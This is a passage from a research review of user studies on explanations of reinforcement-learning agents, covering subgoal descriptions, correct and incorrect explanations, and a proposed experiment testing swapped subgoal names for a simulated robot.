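| Avoiding bad advice | Significantly better than with actions alone (t = 2.80) and causal chains (t = 2.95), in the Asian game |
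| Plan cost with a reliable adviser | Significantly lower than with no adviser in the Italian game (t = 3.46) and the Asian game (t = 4.00) |
| Plan cost in the final game, without an adviser | Significantly lower than for people who had received actions alone from the unreliable adviser (t = 2.83 and 2.87 for the two subgoal groups) |

The averages appear only in charts, but with 15 people per group, the t values for avoiding bad advice correspond to differences of about one standard deviation. These are large effects, but the estimates are imprecise because the groups are small. In a separate test, 20 people who watched clips of the game also preferred the subgoal messages to the other two types.

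Subgoal descriptions probably help because they reveal the purpose of an action. If the salad is due first and the message says "for the pasta meal", the player can see that the action is premature. The player can't tell this from "Chop the tomato", and a list of three meals obscures it. The description helps only if it correctly names the purpose of a bad action.

The unaided result suggests that the subgoal groups learned something that lasted after the adviser was gone. Das and colleagues conclude that these groups learned the task better than those who had received causal chains or actions alone. But both significant differences they report for the final game are only with people who had received bare actions from the unreliable adviser. They report no significant advantage over people who had never had an adviser, so practice alone may teach about as much. The statistics are also odd,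 because seven groups of 15 should give 98 degrees of freedom, but the tests for the final game have 67, which would fit about 74 participants instead of 105.

The designers supplied the subgoals, which were the names of the meals. The adviser was a planning program, not a trained agent, and a template produced the sentences. The study therefore supports the claim that correct subgoals help novices judge advice, but it does not test subgoals found in trajectories. Das and colleagues suggest combining their explanations with automatic subgoal discovery.

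Other studies test how well people detect an agent's errors, but don't use subgoals. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), 13 graduate students searched for the event that made a simulated driver go out of control. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to see explanations or not, and asked them to identify why an agent had failed. Either design would also work for testing explanations based on a subgoal hierarchy.

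### Correcting the agent

Correction has the least evidence behind it, and a proper test has to measure what the agent does afterwards. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) sets up such a test with a real robot arm that has not learned to account for something important, such as a nearby person or laptop. People demonstrate the right behaviour after getting no feedback, watching the robot's current behaviour, or getting an explanation that names the missing feature. The test is whether the robot learns a better reward from the demonstrations that follow an explanation.

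In *InterPReT* (2026), people without technical training restructure a driving policy with instructions and then train it with demonstrations. The evaluation includes tracks the participants did not use in training. For the diamond robot, the equivalent would be to let a person remove the board's branch from the tree, and then check on several maps that the robot fetches the wheel.

### People have not yet used discovered hierarchies

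No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people could predict, check or correct an agent using its automatically discovered subgoal hierarchy. The closest studies use hand-designed hierarchies or address a different question.

*HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026) compares hierarchical with flat explanations of a robot that talks to groups. The hierarchical version divides each decision into steps, such as whether to address one person or everyone, and whether to start a topic or respond. Twenty people rated its explanations more helpful and preferred them. But the researchers chose the steps, and people can prefer an explanation even if it doesn't help them predict what the robot will do.

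*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) had people watch videos of agents trained with hierarchical or flat rewards and judge how well each agent followed a written specification. They judged the agents' behaviour, so the results do not show whether a description of the hierarchy would have helped them.

### What a wrong name could cost

Nobody has measured how people respond to a hierarchy whose subgoal names fit all the data but are wrong. Two experiments with other kinds of explanation suggest what to expect.

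In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify curves. Each curve had a highlighted region that supposedly showed what the AI had used. In three of the four groups, the highlight was shifted sideways and covered only part of the correct region, much as a discovery method might pick a corridor square next to the real subgoal.

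| Highlight on the right region | Correct predictions | People who agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | not stated in the text |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

With the two least accurate highlights, people did little better than the 50 per cent that guessing would give, yet well over a third still felt that they understood. Good predictions did not guarantee understanding either. Of the 23 people who scored at least 80 per cent with perfect highlights, only 12 could describe the rule correctly.

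In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) tested a case closer to a swapped name, where the advice is right but the reason is wrong. People classified buildings by architectural style with help from a language model. For one group, the model named the right style but described features of another. When the 160 participants in four groups later worked alone, those who had seen correct explanations classified 72.5 per cent of buildings correctly, and those who had seen wrong ones 63.3 per cent. People who had received advice without explanations scored 65.4 per cent, and those who had received no help scored 51.3 per cent.

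Spitzer and colleagues treat the gap between correct and wrong explanations as significant, but its p-value is 0.085, so it could be due to chance. Wrong explanations also did no clear harm to later accuracy compared with advice alone. However, when people had to describe the styles in words, those given wrong explanations scored only 54.6 per cent, compared with 62.4 per cent for those given advice alone (p = 0.046).

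On this evidence, correct subgoal names probably help, and the kitchen study gives a plausible reason why. Wrong names are dangerous because they are hard to notice. A robot's success in every episode seems to confirm the labels on its tree, and a reader's sense of understanding is a poor check on whether those labels are correct.

### An experiment that would decide

One could settle the matter with a simulated version of the diamond robot, in which the experimenter knows the true names. Suppose the trained robot prefers the board whenever both objects are available. A discovery method produces the tree from its trajectories, and five groups of people see the same recordings with different descriptions:

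- no tree;
- the tree with numbers for names;
- the tree with correct names;
- the tree with "board" and "wheel" swapped;
- the tree with both states labelled "board or wheel".

The recordings should show the objects as unfamiliar shapes, since people would otherwise recognise a board and ignore the label. Each person would answer questions about the tree, predict the robot's route on new maps that include a key to the objects, look for faults in some episodes, and give an instruction such as "don't use the board". The experimenter would run the robot with that instruction and record what it did. People should rate their confidence in every answer, to show whether those shown swapped names notice anything wrong.

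The groups would have to be larger than in most of these studies. If scores vary as much as they did with perfect highlights in Baer and colleagues' experiment, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points with 80 per cent power takes about 90 people per group, or 450 in all.

The numbered tree is the right baseline for the names. Let G be the number of points that correct names add to people's scores, L the number that swapped names take away, and p the probability that the naming method is right. Names help on average if pG > (1 − p)L, which means

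p > L / (G + L).

If correct names raised scores by 12 points and swapped names lowered them by 20, the method would have to name subgoals correctly more than 62.5 per cent of the time to raise the average score. Given only success labels and the task specification, it has a 50 per cent chance of naming the board and the wheel correctly, so naming them would lower scores by 4 points on average. The label "board or wheel" might avoid that loss. Participants in the study by Boggess and colleagues coped well with explanations that marked some conditions as uncertain, and took no longer to answer.
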